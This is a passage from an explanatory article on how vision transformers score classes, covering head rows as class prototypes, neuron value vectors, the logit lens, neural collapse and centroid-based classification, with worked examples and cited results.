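# Class prototypes in neural networks and the neurons aligned with them

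## What are class prototypes and neuron value vectors?

An image classifier is a program that scores a picture against a fixed list of classes, such as "tabby cat" or "sports car". Most neural network classifiers turn the picture into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. In the last step, they compare this vector with a learned vector for each class, called the class prototype, by multiplying the two. A picture whose vector points the same way as the cat prototype gets a high score for cat.

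In a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models and many image classifiers, much of the picture's vector comes from neurons. Each neuron can add only one fixed vector, called its value vector, in varying amounts. A value vector has as many entries as a class prototype, so a researcher can compare the two using the network's weights alone.

Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, extended this comparison from language models to vision transformers. The claim at issue is that a vision transformer predicts a class because neurons whose value vectors point along that class's prototype fire and add that direction to the network's internal state. This claim is based on their work, but their own wording is more careful. They write that building class representations relies "partly" on such neurons,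 and they do not specify what makes the neurons fire.

### The parts of a vision transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which adapts an architecture for text with as few changes as possible. The network cuts the image into square patches, flattens each patch into a list of pixel values and maps that list linearly to a vector of fixed width. It then adds a learned position vector, which marks where the patch was in the image, to produce an image token. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, gives 196 image tokens. The network also puts one more vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. The class token starts out identical for every image, so any information it holds about a particular image at the end must have come from the image tokens.

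All the tokens pass through a stack of blocks, twelve in the "Base" model, and each block contains an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The attention layer moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a query, compares that query with a key from every token, turns the matches into weights, and uses those weights to compute a weighted sum of the tokens' values. These keys and values are different from the key and value vectors of neurons. The MLP layer processes each token separately, using the same learned weights for every token.

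Neither layer overwrites a token's vector. Each computes an update and adds it to what is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream and point out that it is simply the sum of the starting vector and every layer's output so far. For the class token after $L$ blocks:

$$x_{\text{cls}} = x_{\text{cls}}^{0} + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\text{attention}_l + \text{MLP}_l\right)$$

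Everything below depends on this sum. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) uses it for the image encoder of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with text. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) breaks it down further, by attention head and token, but notes that this finer breakdown does not carry over directly to model variants that restrict attention to windows or grids.

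### The classification head and its rows

The classification head is a matrix with one row $e_c$ for each class $c$. Its dot product with the final class token is the logit, the raw score of the class:

$$z_c = e_c \cdot x_{\text{cls}}, \qquad p_c = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k)}$$

The second formula is the softmax, which turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Most implementations also add a class-specific constant to each logit, and no neuron can change this constant. Some vision transformers feed the head the average of the image tokens instead of the class token.

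The fine-tuned network has one row per class. During pre-training, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a head with a hidden layer. For fine-tuning, they replaced it with a single matrix, initialized to zero, for the classes of the new task. Vilas and colleagues call the rows of this matrix class prototypes because they assume that each row encodes the pattern whose detection determines the class's probability. Training pushes the cat row to separate cats from the other classes, which it can do without resembling a typical cat.

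Writers on neural networks use "prototype" for at least five things:

- A head row is the vector of learned weights that scores one class, and "class prototype" always has this meaning below.
- A class centroid is the average internal vector of the examples of one class.
- A part prototype is a learned vector that stands for one visual part of a class, such as a beak, in a network designed around such vectors.
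- A representative example is a real image that someone picks out of a dataset as typical of its class.
- A synthesised image is a picture that an optimisation procedure builds from scratch to push a class's score up.

### A neuron as a key and a value

An MLP layer multiplies a token's vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width. The middle stage is typically four times as wide as the residual stream, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The Base vision transformer follows this ratio, with 3,072 neurons per layer and a residual stream of width 768. Its twelve layers have 36,864 neurons in total.

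Multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix is the same as adding up the matrix's rows, each scaled by one of the numbers. The whole layer therefore splits into one term per neuron:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j v_j + b, \qquad a_j = \text{GELU}(k_j \cdot \hat{x} + b_j)$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the token's vector after a normalisation step, and $b$ and $b_j$ are learned constants. The key vector $k_j$ holds the neuron's input weights. The better the token matches the key, the larger the neuron's activation $a_j$. The value vector $v_j$ is the direction that the neuron adds. GELU, the non-linear function, leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and flattens very negative ones to nearly zero. In between it dips to about −0.17, so a neuron can also subtract a little of its value vector. Each neuron has a separate activation at every token, but its key and value stay fixed.

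The names "key" and "value" come from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer language model, retrieved the 25 text fragments that activated each neuron most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key; one neuron, for instance, responded to text about television shows. The match between keys and values was much weaker. In the upper layers, at most about 3.5% of neurons had a value vector whose most favoured word was the actual next word in the text that activated the neuron most. Chance would give 0.0004%, so the pairing is real, but this strict test found no match for most neurons. The architecture doesn't force a key to match its value, so a neuron that adds the cat direction doesn't necessarily detect cats.

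### What one neuron adds to a class score

Suppose an MLP layer has just updated the class token and only the classification head remains. The logit is a dot product with a sum, so it is also a sum of dot products:

$$z_c = e_c \cdot x_{\text{rest}} + \sum_j a_j \,(e_c \cdot v_j)$$

where $x_{\text{rest}}$ is everything in the class token that these neurons did not add. The term $a_j(e_c \cdot v_j)$ is the neuron's logit contribution to class $c$. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, worked out the same expression for language models, with words in the place of classes. The dot product depends only on the weights, while the activation changes with the input.

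The dot product also equals the length of $e_c$ times the length of $v_j$ times the cosine of the angle between them. That cosine is the neuron's prototype alignment, which is the basis for the measures researchers have built on these definitions. It leaves out both lengths and the activation, so a perfectly aligned neuron contributes nothing when its activation is zero, and a long value vector can contribute a lot even if it is poorly aligned.

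An example with two dimensions and three classes shows what else the cosine leaves out. Let the cat prototype be (1, 0), the dog prototype (0.6, 0.8) and the car prototype (−1, 0), and let the class token start at zero. Neuron 1 has value vector (2, 0) and activation 0.5, so it adds (1, 0), which equals the cat prototype. Neuron 2 has value vector (0, −1) and activation 1, and its cosine with the cat prototype is zero.

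| | Class token | Cat: logit, probability | Dog: logit, probability | Car: logit, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 alone | (1, 0) | 1.0, 55.4% | 0.6, 37.1% | −1.0, 7.5% |
| Neurons 1 and 2 | (1, −1) | 1.0, 69.6% | −0.2, 21.0% | −1.0, 9.4% |

Neuron 2 doesn't change the cat logit, but it raises the probability of cat from about 55% to about 70% because it lowers the logit of dog, the next most likely class, by 0.8. A search for neurons aligned with the cat prototype would miss neuron 2.

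The softmax output depends only on differences between logits, so the choice between cat and dog depends on the difference between their prototypes, (0.4, −0.8). Neuron 2 has a cosine of 0.89 with that difference, compared with only 0.45 for neuron 1, but neuron 1 has the higher cosine with the cat prototype alone.

A positive contribution can even lower a class's probability. Put in place of neuron 2 a neuron that adds (0.6, 0.8), the dog direction. It contributes +0.6 to the cat logit, but +1 to the dog logit, and cat falls from 55% to 49%. Geva and colleagues state in their 2022 paper that a positive dot product raises the probability of a word. That holds only if the denominator of the softmax stays constant, and it does not, since the neuron changes the other logits too. If $\Delta_k$ is the neuron's contribution to class $k$, the new probability is

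$$p'_c = \frac{p_c\, e^{\Delta_c}}{\sum_k p_k\, e^{\Delta_k}}$$

so class $c$ gains only when $e^{\Delta_c}$ exceeds the average of $e^{\Delta_k}$ over all classes, weighted by their current probabilities.

A neuron has no fixed share of a probability, because its effect depends on what has already been added to the class token. If the class token starts at zero, adding neuron 2 raises the probability of cat from 33% to 41%, a gain of 8 points. Adding it after neuron 1 raises the probability by 14 points. *IG-Lens* (2026) applies the final head to each layer's input and output and credits the layer with the change in probability, so the shares add up. Those shares are for whole layers in a particular order, so they don't give each neuron a fixed share.

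### What lies between a neuron and the head

The formula for the logit contribution is exact only when nothing but the head follows the neuron, but most neurons are followed by other layers. An MLP layer in block 5 of 12 adds its vectors to a stream that seven more attention layers and seven more MLP layers take as input, and any of these can amplify, transform or cancel the addition. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of cancelling in language models, where the output weights of some neurons point almost opposite to their input weights. In *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, Joseph says that applying the head to an early layer amounts to deleting all the layers in between.

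A neuron that fires on an image token affects the prediction even less directly. The head reads only the class token, so the neuron's addition matters only if a later attention layer carries it to the class token. No attention layer follows the MLP in the last block, so that MLP's updates to image tokens have no effect on the prediction. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (2024) measured the influence neurons have through later attention layers. This influence was significant only for neurons in fairly late MLP layers, and for any single neuron in fewer than 2% of images. The logit contribution formula does not capture this influence.

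Even in the last block one step usually remains. Dosovitskiy and colleagues placed a normalisation layer, LayerNorm, between the final class token and the head; the formulas of Vilas and colleagues omit it. LayerNorm subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each entry by a learned weight $\gamma$ and adds a learned constant. The mean and the weights cause little trouble, because a researcher can fold them into the head: multiply each prototype entry by entry with $\gamma$, subtract the average of the result from every entry, and use this adjusted prototype $\tilde{e}_c$ in place of $e_c$. The neuron's term becomes

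$$\frac{a_j\,(\tilde{e}_c \cdot v_j)}{\sigma}$$

Cosines with the adjusted prototype can differ from cosines with the raw row. In GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI, Geva and colleagues compared the top 30 words of each value vector with and without LayerNorm. On average, the words common to both lists made up 64.5% of all the different words on the two lists, which corresponds to about 23 or 24 shared words out of 30. For random vectors, the overlap was roughly zero. So LayerNorm mostly preserves the direction, though it changes about a fifth of the top words.

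The division by $\sigma$ is harder to deal with, because $\sigma$ depends on the whole class token, including what the neuron has just added. The cat-dog example shows the effect if the network divides by the root mean square of the entries, as a simpler relative of LayerNorm does. With neuron 1 alone, the state (1, 0) becomes (1.41, 0) and the cat logit is 1.41. With neuron 2 added, the state (1, −1) stays as it is and the cat logit drops to 1. The formula gives neuron 2 a contribution of zero to cat, yet its presence costs cat 0.41. (Cat's probability still goes up, from 61% to 70%.)

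Researchers usually treat $\sigma$ as a constant. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting error for attention heads in the smallest GPT-2. For each head, they compared the estimate at constant $\sigma$ with the change in the correct word's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final residual stream. The average gap was 49% of the average effect. In a version of the model retrained to work without LayerNorm, the gap was zero. The error may be larger or smaller for neurons in a vision transformer. A single neuron shifts $\sigma$ less than a whole attention head does, but its logit contribution is also smaller, so the relative error need not be smaller.

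## Does each class have a single direction in representation space?

A class usually doesn't have a single direction. Both the head row $e_c$, which produces the class's score, and the class centroid $\mu_c$, the average final vector of its examples, could count as its direction. In networks that train for long enough under the right conditions, the two end up parallel. Large vision and language models mostly don't meet those conditions, so their rows and centroids are different vectors, though they often lead to similar answers. Even the row is only defined up to adding the same vector to every class's row.

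### How a row and a centroid can differ

Suppose a head has to tell cats from dogs in two dimensions. The cat centroid is (1, 0) and the dog centroid is (−1, 0). Images of both animals vary a lot, but only along the diagonal (1, 1), perhaps because of the lighting. A brightly lit dog might be at (2, 3).

If the head scores cats with the centroid direction (1, 0), this dog gets a score of 2 and is mistaken for a cat. The row (1, −1) instead gives every cat a score of 1 and every dog a score of −1, because the lighting cancels out. This row is at 45 degrees to the cat centroid, a cosine similarity of 0.71.

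A neuron with value vector (0, −1) has a cosine of zero with the cat centroid but 0.71 with the cat row, and it raises the cat score. The row is the relevant vector for claims about what produces the score, while the centroid describes what cat images have in common. The word "prototype" suggests that one vector serves both purposes, which needs to be checked in each network.

### Predictions fix only the differences between rows

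Now add the same vector $u$ to every row of a head. Each logit grows by $u \cdot x$, where $x$ is the final vector of the image. That number is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax:

$$\frac{\exp(z_c + u \cdot x)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k + u \cdot x)} = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k)}$$

Infinitely many heads therefore make identical predictions on every possible image. The predictions do determine the difference between any two rows, since, leaving aside the constants that many heads add,

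$$\log\frac{p_c}{p_k} = (e_c - e_k)\cdot x$$

This makes the cosine between a neuron and a raw row partly arbitrary. For example, adding (3, 0) to each of the three earlier prototypes, cat (1, 0), dog (0.6, 0.8) and car (−1, 0), gives the rows (4, 0), (3.6, 0.8) and (2, 0). The probabilities don't change, but the cat and car rows now point in the same direction. Neuron 1, with value vector (2, 0), still pushes the prediction towards cat and away from car, yet it now has a cosine of 1 with both rows.

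Subtracting the average row $\bar e$ from every row solves this problem. Adding $u$ to every row also adds $u$ to the average, so the centred rows $e_c - \bar e$ do not change. Neuron 2 has the value vector (0, −1), and the table gives the cosines of neurons 1 and 2 with the three classes.

| | Neuron 1: cat, dog, car | Neuron 2: cat, dog, car |
|---|---|---|
| Original rows | 1.00, 0.60, −1.00 | 0.00, −0.80, 0.00 |
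| Rows plus (3, 0) | 1.00, 0.98, 1.00 | 0.00, −0.22, 0.00 |
| Centred rows | 0.95, 0.60, −0.98 | 0.32, −0.80, 0.22 |

Centring also picks up something that the raw cosine missed. Neuron 2 raises the probability of cat by lowering the dog logit, and its cosine with cat goes from zero to 0.32. The reason is that

$$v \cdot (e_c - \bar e) = \frac{1}{C}\sum_k v \cdot (e_c - e_k)$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. The centred dot product is the neuron's average push for class $c$ over each class in the head. All classes have equal weight in this average, so among 1,000 classes a neuron that only separates cats from dogs still gets very little credit. Centring removes the arbitrary part of the row, but a researcher who cares about one particular confusion has to use the difference between those two rows.

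(The adjustment for LayerNorm also subtracts an average, but over the entries of a single row. Centring averages over classes. Both operations are linear, so their order doesn't matter.)

How much centring changes depends on how the head was trained. Weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, favours a centred head, because subtracting the average row from every row reduces their total squared length. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, doesn't move the average, because its gradients on the rows sum to zero for each training image. A head that starts at zero, as the fine-tuning head of Dosovitskiy and colleagues does, therefore stays centred under plain gradient descent. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight separately, can move the average away from zero. The size of the average row can be computed directly from the weights.

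### Neural collapse

In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) found conditions under which rows and centroids converge. They trained VGG, ResNet and DenseNet convolutional networks on seven image datasets with the same number of images in every class, and kept training well after the networks classified practically every training image correctly. During this terminal phase, four things happened together, which they named neural collapse. Here $\mu_G$ is the average vector over all training images.

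- Variation within classes vanishes: the vector of every training image approaches the centroid of its class.
- The centred centroids $\mu_c - \mu_G$ approach equal lengths and equal angles, with a cosine of $-1/(C-1)$ between any two. This arrangement is called a simplex equiangular tight frame.
- Each head row becomes parallel to the centred centroid of its class, with the same scale factor for all classes. This is self-duality.
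- The head's choice approaches the class whose centroid is nearest to the image's vector.

The cosine follows from the symmetry. Scale the centred centroids to length one and call the common cosine $q$. The vectors sum to zero, because someone has subtracted their average, so the squared length of the sum is zero as well:

$$0 = C + C(C-1)\,q \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = -\frac{1}{C-1}$$

The squared length of the sum of K unit vectors can't be negative, so if every pair has the same cosine, that cosine can't be lower than −1/(K − 1). At this limit, three class directions are 120 degrees apart. With 1,000 classes the cosine is about −0.001, so the directions are almost at right angles.

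Self-duality follows from the other properties, at least in a simplified setting. For fixed features and a squared-error loss, Webb and Lowe showed in 1990 that the best head is

$$W = \frac{1}{C}\, M^{\top} \Sigma_T^{\dagger}$$

where the columns of $M$ are the centred centroids, $\Sigma_T$ is the covariance of all the training vectors, and the dagger denotes a generalised inverse. The inverse covariance turns a row away from directions in which images vary for reasons unrelated to class. In the example of the cats and dogs, it turns the row away from the lighting diagonal. Once the variation within classes is gone and the centroids form a simplex, the covariance is the same in every direction the centroids span. Its inverse then only rescales the centroids, and each row comes out parallel to its own. Papyan and colleagues prove a similar result for cross-entropy. In that proof the requirements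 on the head involve only differences between rows, and the solution is the head with the smallest weights, which is why it comes out centred.

The networks in their experiments differ in several ways from the vision transformers in which researchers look for aligned neurons. None was a transformer, and the ImageNet networks were trained on only 600 images per class, without data augmentation (random crops and similar changes to the training images). The three ImageNet networks ended with test accuracies between 50% and 64%. Test accuracy fell for two of them during the terminal phase, including the DenseNet, which went from 65.0% to 62.4%. On the six smaller datasets, it rose in 17 of 18 cases. So on ImageNet there may be little reason to train for as long as collapse requires.

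An explanation of predictions also has to hold for new images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet18 whose training images collapse doesn't show the same collapse on test images, and that in several settings stronger collapse in training went with worse test performance. But the nearest-centroid property did carry over to test images in the experiments of Papyan and colleagues, where the head's choice and the nearest centroid disagreed on fewer test images as training went on. Both findings can hold because a new image can be far from its class's centroid and still be closer to it than to any other.

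### Where the conditions fail

*Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) lists four conditions for neural collapse. The number of classes must not exceed the number of dimensions plus one, the classes must be equally common, near-identical inputs must have the same label, and training must continue after the error reaches zero.

The first condition fails for a standard vision transformer. A simplex of $C$ classes needs $C-1$ dimensions, and the Base model has only 768 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Its centroids can spread out fairly evenly, but the angles between them cannot all be equal. This alone doesn't prevent rows from lining up with centroids. The larger ImageNet-21K, which many vision models use for pre-training, has 21,841 classes of very different sizes.

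When class sizes are unequal enough, rare classes can lose their separate directions. Wu and Papyan cite theoretical work on this effect, called "minority collapse", in which the classifier's rows for rare classes move towards each other.

*Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that signs of collapse appear before training error reaches zero and then strengthen. If training stops early, a network's rows can therefore be only partly aligned with their centroids, and the degree of alignment has to be measured.

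Language models, whose classes are the words or word pieces (tokens) in their vocabulary, violate all four conditions. Wu and Papyan trained models of 3.4 million to 205 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of synthetic children's stories. The models' widths ranged from 64 to 1,024, far smaller than the vocabulary of 29,233 tokens. The labels are also ambiguous. More than half of the text sequences open with "Once upon a time", and only about three-quarters of those continue with a comma, so no model can predict every next token correctly.

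As models grew and trained for longer, variation within classes shrank and the centroids spread more evenly. The alignment between rows and centroids became more uniform across tokens but did not appear to improve with scale. Self-duality, the property that would make row and centroid interchangeable, therefore did not develop.

The shift argument is a reason for some caution about this result. Wu and Papyan centre the centroids in their cosine formula but not the rows, so a vector shared by all rows would lower the measured alignment without changing any prediction. Centring the rows as well would show how much of the misalignment matters.

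### Classifying by the direction of the rows alone

In *Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes*, Méndez, Confalonieri and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) tested whether the direction of a class's row in the classification head is enough to recognise the class. They took five image encoders pre-trained on ImageNet-21K and picked out the 1,000 head rows for the classes of ordinary ImageNet. They then classified its validation images once with the full head, using its dot products and added constants, and once by choosing the class whose row had the highest cosine with the image's vector.

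| Encoder | Full head | Cosine with rows | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT | 82.71% | 82.10% | 0.61 |
| CAFormer | 80.81% | 80.28% | 0.53 |
| ConvFormer | 80.76% | 80.08% | 0.68 |
| ConvNeXt | 83.29% | 82.67% | 0.62 |
| TinyViT | 82.31% | 81.30% | 1.01 |

The row lengths and added constants therefore hardly matter. This supports using cosines to study class prototypes, but it is only weak evidence that a row resembles its class. Replacing the head's scores with cosines removes only the row lengths and the constants, because the length of the image's vector is the same for all classes. A row that merely separates its class from the others, like (1, −1) for the cats, also passes this test.

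The result still wasn't guaranteed, because in the small example, adding (3, 0) leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but makes a cosine classifier unable to distinguish cat from car. The result therefore means that none of the five heads contains a shared vector with this effect.

Méndez and colleagues also compared BEiT's head rows with averages of 1 to 50 images per class. They found each class's nearest neighbours among the other classes, once using the vectors from BEiT and once using the vectors CLIP's text encoder gives to the class names, and measured how much the two sets overlapped. In this test, the head rows matched the text better than the averages did, with 3, 5 or 10 neighbours.

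The rows also did better than averaged images in a practical task. They trained a small network to translate text vectors into BEiT's image space, using either 1,000 rows or 1,000 averaged images, each paired with its class name. The top caption retrieved for a photograph was correct 32.3% of the time with rows and 21.1% with averaged images. One possible reason is that an average also contains whatever the images of a class share, such as a typical background, while a row keeps mainly what distinguishes the class from others. But the comparison isn't quite even, since the rows come from training on all of ImageNet-21K and the averages from at most 50 images per class.

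Rows and averaged images also occupied separate regions. The mean of the rows was 0.17 away from the mean of the averaged images, compared with about 0.04 expected by chance, and a one-layer classifier told them apart in 399 of 400 test cases. A raw row is clearly not the same as a raw centroid. However, a constant offset between the two groups could produce both findings, and an offset that all rows share has no effect on predictions. When Méndez and colleagues moved the rows onto the images' mean, neither classification nor retrieval improved. That test measured how useful the moved rows are for matching text, but it didn't measure the angle between each centred row and its centred centroid.

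### Classifying by centroids alone

The opposite test is to discard the head and classify with centroids. Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026), in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, did this for 36 pre-trained models: 15 for vision, 18 for language and 3 for audio. They standardised every dimension to mean zero and variance one, which also centres the centroids. They then scored an image by its dot product with each centroid, scaled to length one, leaving the image itself out of the average. (They call the centroid a prototype.)

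Centroids did almost as well as a linear classifier trained on the same vectors, which was 4.7 points more accurate on average for the vision models. For a supervised ViT-B/16, the type of network at issue in the claim about neurons, the centroids were ahead by half a point, and the same classes tended to be easy or hard for both methods (a correlation of 0.94). The trained classifier led by 6.3 points for language models that predict the next word and by 12.1 points for those that fill in masked words, where the correlation was only 0.58. In that last group, the classifier's weight vectors must use something that the centroids lack. Similar accuracy in the other groups doesn't prove that the weight vectors and centroids are parallel, and the classifier was a new one, not the models' original head.

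Their most detailed results are for the largest DINOv3, a vision transformer with 7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. It learned from images without labels, so it has no head rows, and the centroid is the only candidate for a class direction until someone trains a head. Classifying images with centroids gives 85.5% accuracy on ImageNet.

Three quantities describe a class $k$. An image's vector is the centroid $c_k$ plus a residual, which is whatever makes this image different from the average of its class. The class radius $R$ is the typical length of the residual (its root mean square) divided by the length of the centroid. The fraction $\sigma_m^2$ is the share of the residual variance that lies along the centroid of class $m$, which can be the class itself or a rival. Dividing all scores by the length of $c_k$, an image's scores for its own class and for a rival $m$ are

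$$t_k = 1 + R\,\sigma_k s_k, \qquad t_m = g_m + R\,\sigma_m s_m$$

where $g_m$ is the cosine between the two centroids, and $s_k$ and $s_m$ vary from image to image with mean zero and variance one. The classifier is right when $t_k$ exceeds $t_m$ for every rival.

Under neural collapse the radius would be zero. In DINOv3 it averages 1.5, so the typical residual is longer than the centroid. Accuracy falls steeply as the radius grows within the observed range of 0.4 to 4.3. Avidan and colleagues calculate that if residuals pointed in random directions, errors would start only at a radius of around 20, because a random vector in 4,096 dimensions has almost no component along any particular centroid. The radius alone doesn't explain the fall, since accuracy runs from 61.8% to 99.6% among 89 classes with a radius between 1.2 and 1.3.

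The direction of the residuals makes the difference. In 93% of classes, the residuals vary more along the class's own centroid than along any other class's centroid. Some leopard images, for example, have a large component along the leopard direction, and others have a small one. Average accuracy is 87.4% in the classes where this holds and 60.1% in the remaining 70. The alignment is strong enough that the residuals carry class information without the centroid. When Avidan and colleagues scaled up the residuals until the centroid's contribution was negligible, accuracy was still 39.2%, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

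### What rotating the residuals shows

To test whether this alignment causes the errors, Avidan and colleagues rotated the residuals of each class around its centroid, using a different random rotation for each class. This preserves the centroids, the radius, and the distances between images of the same class, and removes only the relation between the residuals and the centroids. Accuracy rose from 85.5% to 100%, and to at least 99.9% in the other models for which they list the result.

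Their averages for DINOv3 show why the effect is so large. Against a class's hardest rival, $g_m$ is 0.29, $\sigma_m$ is 0.12 and $\sigma_k$ is about 0.24. The correct class therefore leads by 0.71 on average, and with a radius of 1.5 the lead has a standard deviation of about 0.40. An image is misclassified if its lead falls more than 1.8 standard deviations below average. After the rotation, the share of the variance along any direction drops to about 1/4,096, which reduces the standard deviation of the lead to roughly 0.03. The lead would then have to fall about 25 standard deviations below average for the image to be misclassified.

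These models make errors only when the variation runs along the centroids. Neither the amount of variation nor the closeness of the centroids is enough to produce errors. A further rotation that also scrambled the angles between centroids made almost no difference.

The test has limits. The rotation needs each image's correct label to choose the centroid to rotate around, so no classifier could reach this 100% accuracy on unlabelled images. The result also follows partly from how the classifier is defined. When a classifier scores images by dot products with centroids, only the part of the residual that lies along those centroids can cause errors, and any random rotation in thousands of dimensions removes nearly all of that part. The rotation changes stored vectors after the network has finished, so it doesn't show which neurons or layers produced the residuals. It also removes useful variation,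 such as the extra leopard direction in an especially clear picture of a leopard, along with the harmful kind.

Each class competes with only a few others. Avidan and colleagues ranked the rivals of each class by $\sigma_m$ and restricted the classifier's choice to the class and its top rivals. With six rivals, accuracy was within 3 percentage points of the accuracy on all 1,000 classes, and with 37 it was within 1 point. On average, a single rival is the strongest competitor for more than half of a class's roughly 1,300 images, and about 14 rivals cover 90%. The leopard's top rivals include the snow leopard, the jaguar and the cheetah. Other rivals are things that appear in the same pictures, such as the plate for the king crab and the stage for the flute.

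The formulas above predict each class's accuracy from its 20 strongest rivals. With one fitted correction per model, the correlation between predicted and measured accuracy averages 0.95 across the 36 models. Without the correction, the predictions are about 6 points too high, because extreme residuals are more common than in a normal distribution.

Larger models improve without moving towards collapse. Across six Qwen3 language models, accuracy rose from 41% in the smallest to 57% in the largest, while the average radius grew from 1.98 to 2.20. The direction of the variation improved, shifting from the rivals' centroids towards the class's own. In the DINOv3 family, the ratio of $\sigma_k$ to the hardest rival's $\sigma_m$ rose from 1.06 to 2.01.

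How well centroids classify also depends on the layer. In the vision transformers, they do best in the last layer, which feeds the head. In the language models that predict the next word, they do best one to three layers earlier. Centroid accuracy in the largest Qwen3 drops from 56.6% at its best layer to 47.0% at the last, so its classes are less well organised around their centroids in the last layer.

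If a class has equally few competing classes under a trained head, a few differences between the head's weight rows, such as leopard minus jaguar and leopard minus cheetah, determine most of a vision transformer's decisions about that class.

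## How is the alignment between neurons and class prototypes measured?

Researchers multiply a neuron's value vector by the classification head, as if it were a final class token, and check which classes score highest. The same multiplication works for any token's vector in the residual stream and for any layer's output, since they all have the same width. Vilas and colleagues built five measures on this operation. One, the class-value agreement score, uses only the model's weights to compare value vectors with class prototypes. The other four need images because they concern what the tokens contain, what a layer adds or which neurons fire.

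### Reading value vectors as words

The operation comes from work on language models, where the final matrix has one row per word. The logit lens, a technique from 2020, takes the running vector after a middle layer, skips the remaining layers and multiplies the vector by that matrix. The result is a score for every possible next word. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the technique fails to give plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where it seems to work, a feature may have different directions in different layers, and the final matrix fits only the last layer.

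In their 2020 paper, Geva and colleagues used the same multiplication to find each value vector's top-ranked word. They then tested whether that word matched the neuron's key. At most about 3.5% of neurons passed this strict test, and almost none did in the lower ten layers. One possible explanation they give is that these layers use different directions for the same words. They also ran a more lenient test on the 100 value vectors that gave a single word the highest probability, 97 of which were in the top six layers. For 46 of the 100, at least one of the 50 text fragments that most activated the neuron continued with the top-ranked word.

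Their 2022 paper tested whether a value vector favours a group of related words. Graduate students read the 30 highest-scoring words of each sampled vector and marked any theme that at least four of the words shared. One GPT-2 neuron, for example, favoured "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". The students could assign 55.1% of the words to a theme in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, and 37% in GPT-2. For random vectors, the figures were 22.7% and 16%. People evidently find some themes even in the words of random vectors, so only the difference between the real and random figures counts as evidence. The outputs of whole layers were harder to interpret than single value vectors. The students could assign only 19.7% and 11.8% of the words from these outputs to a theme, excluding themes made up of stop words and punctuation.

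A value vector can also push words down. To compare this effect with promotion, Geva and colleagues took the ten neurons with the largest additions in each layer of a 24-layer GPT-2, where the size of an addition is the activation times the length of the value vector. When an update moved the model's eventual prediction into first place, these neurons' average score for that word was 1.3. When an update moved a word out of first place, their average score for that word was still 0.1, so it lost its place mainly because other words gained more. Some neurons did push words down, with scores as low as −4.9, but overall the result supports looking for promoted outputs, at least in language models.

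Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended the projection to all of a model's weights, including key vectors and attention matrices. They tested it by using the vocabulary to translate a film-review classifier into a second model that had never been trained on the task. In 30% of cases the result reached 70% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, so the translation preserves some of what the weights do. They left out LayerNorm, arguing that it changes only the size of an update. This is true of the division by $\sigma$, but LayerNorm's learned weights can also change the update's direction.

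### What changes with classes and image patches

GPT-2 uses the same matrix to turn words into vectors at the start and vectors into word scores at the end, so Dar and colleagues could interpret both keys and values as lists of words. Joseph points out that a vision transformer has no such shared matrix, because its inputs are patches of pixels. Its head can be used to interpret the value vectors but not the keys, so Vilas and colleagues project only the values and leave the keys to future work. Their measures can record when a neuron fires, but not which visual pattern makes it fire.

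Training also gives less reason to expect the projection to work for every token in a vision transformer than in GPT-2. GPT-2 learns to predict the next word at every position in a text. In a standard vision transformer, the head receives only the final class token, so nothing directly trains the image tokens to give meaningful results when multiplied by the head's weights.

The number of outputs also matters. Dar and colleagues' framework assumes that scores can be translated back into vectors without loss, which requires at least as many outputs as dimensions. GPT-2 meets this condition, with 50,257 outputs, one per word piece, and a width of 768 in its smallest version. The Base vision transformer with ImageNet's 1,000 classes meets it too. But one of the seven networks that Vilas and colleagues examined has a head for the 100 classes of the CIFAR100 dataset, so at least 668 of its 768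 dimensions have no effect on any class score. A random vector in that network has only about 13% of its squared length in directions that affect the head's output.

Fewer outputs also make chance matches more common. Unless stated otherwise, the chance levels below are for random, independent directions and 1,000 classes in ViT-B/16, the Base model with patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

### Class identifiability

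To compute class identifiability, Vilas and colleagues multiply a token's vector by the head, sort the classes by their logits and find the position of the correct class $c$, counting from zero:

$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{position of } c}{C}$$

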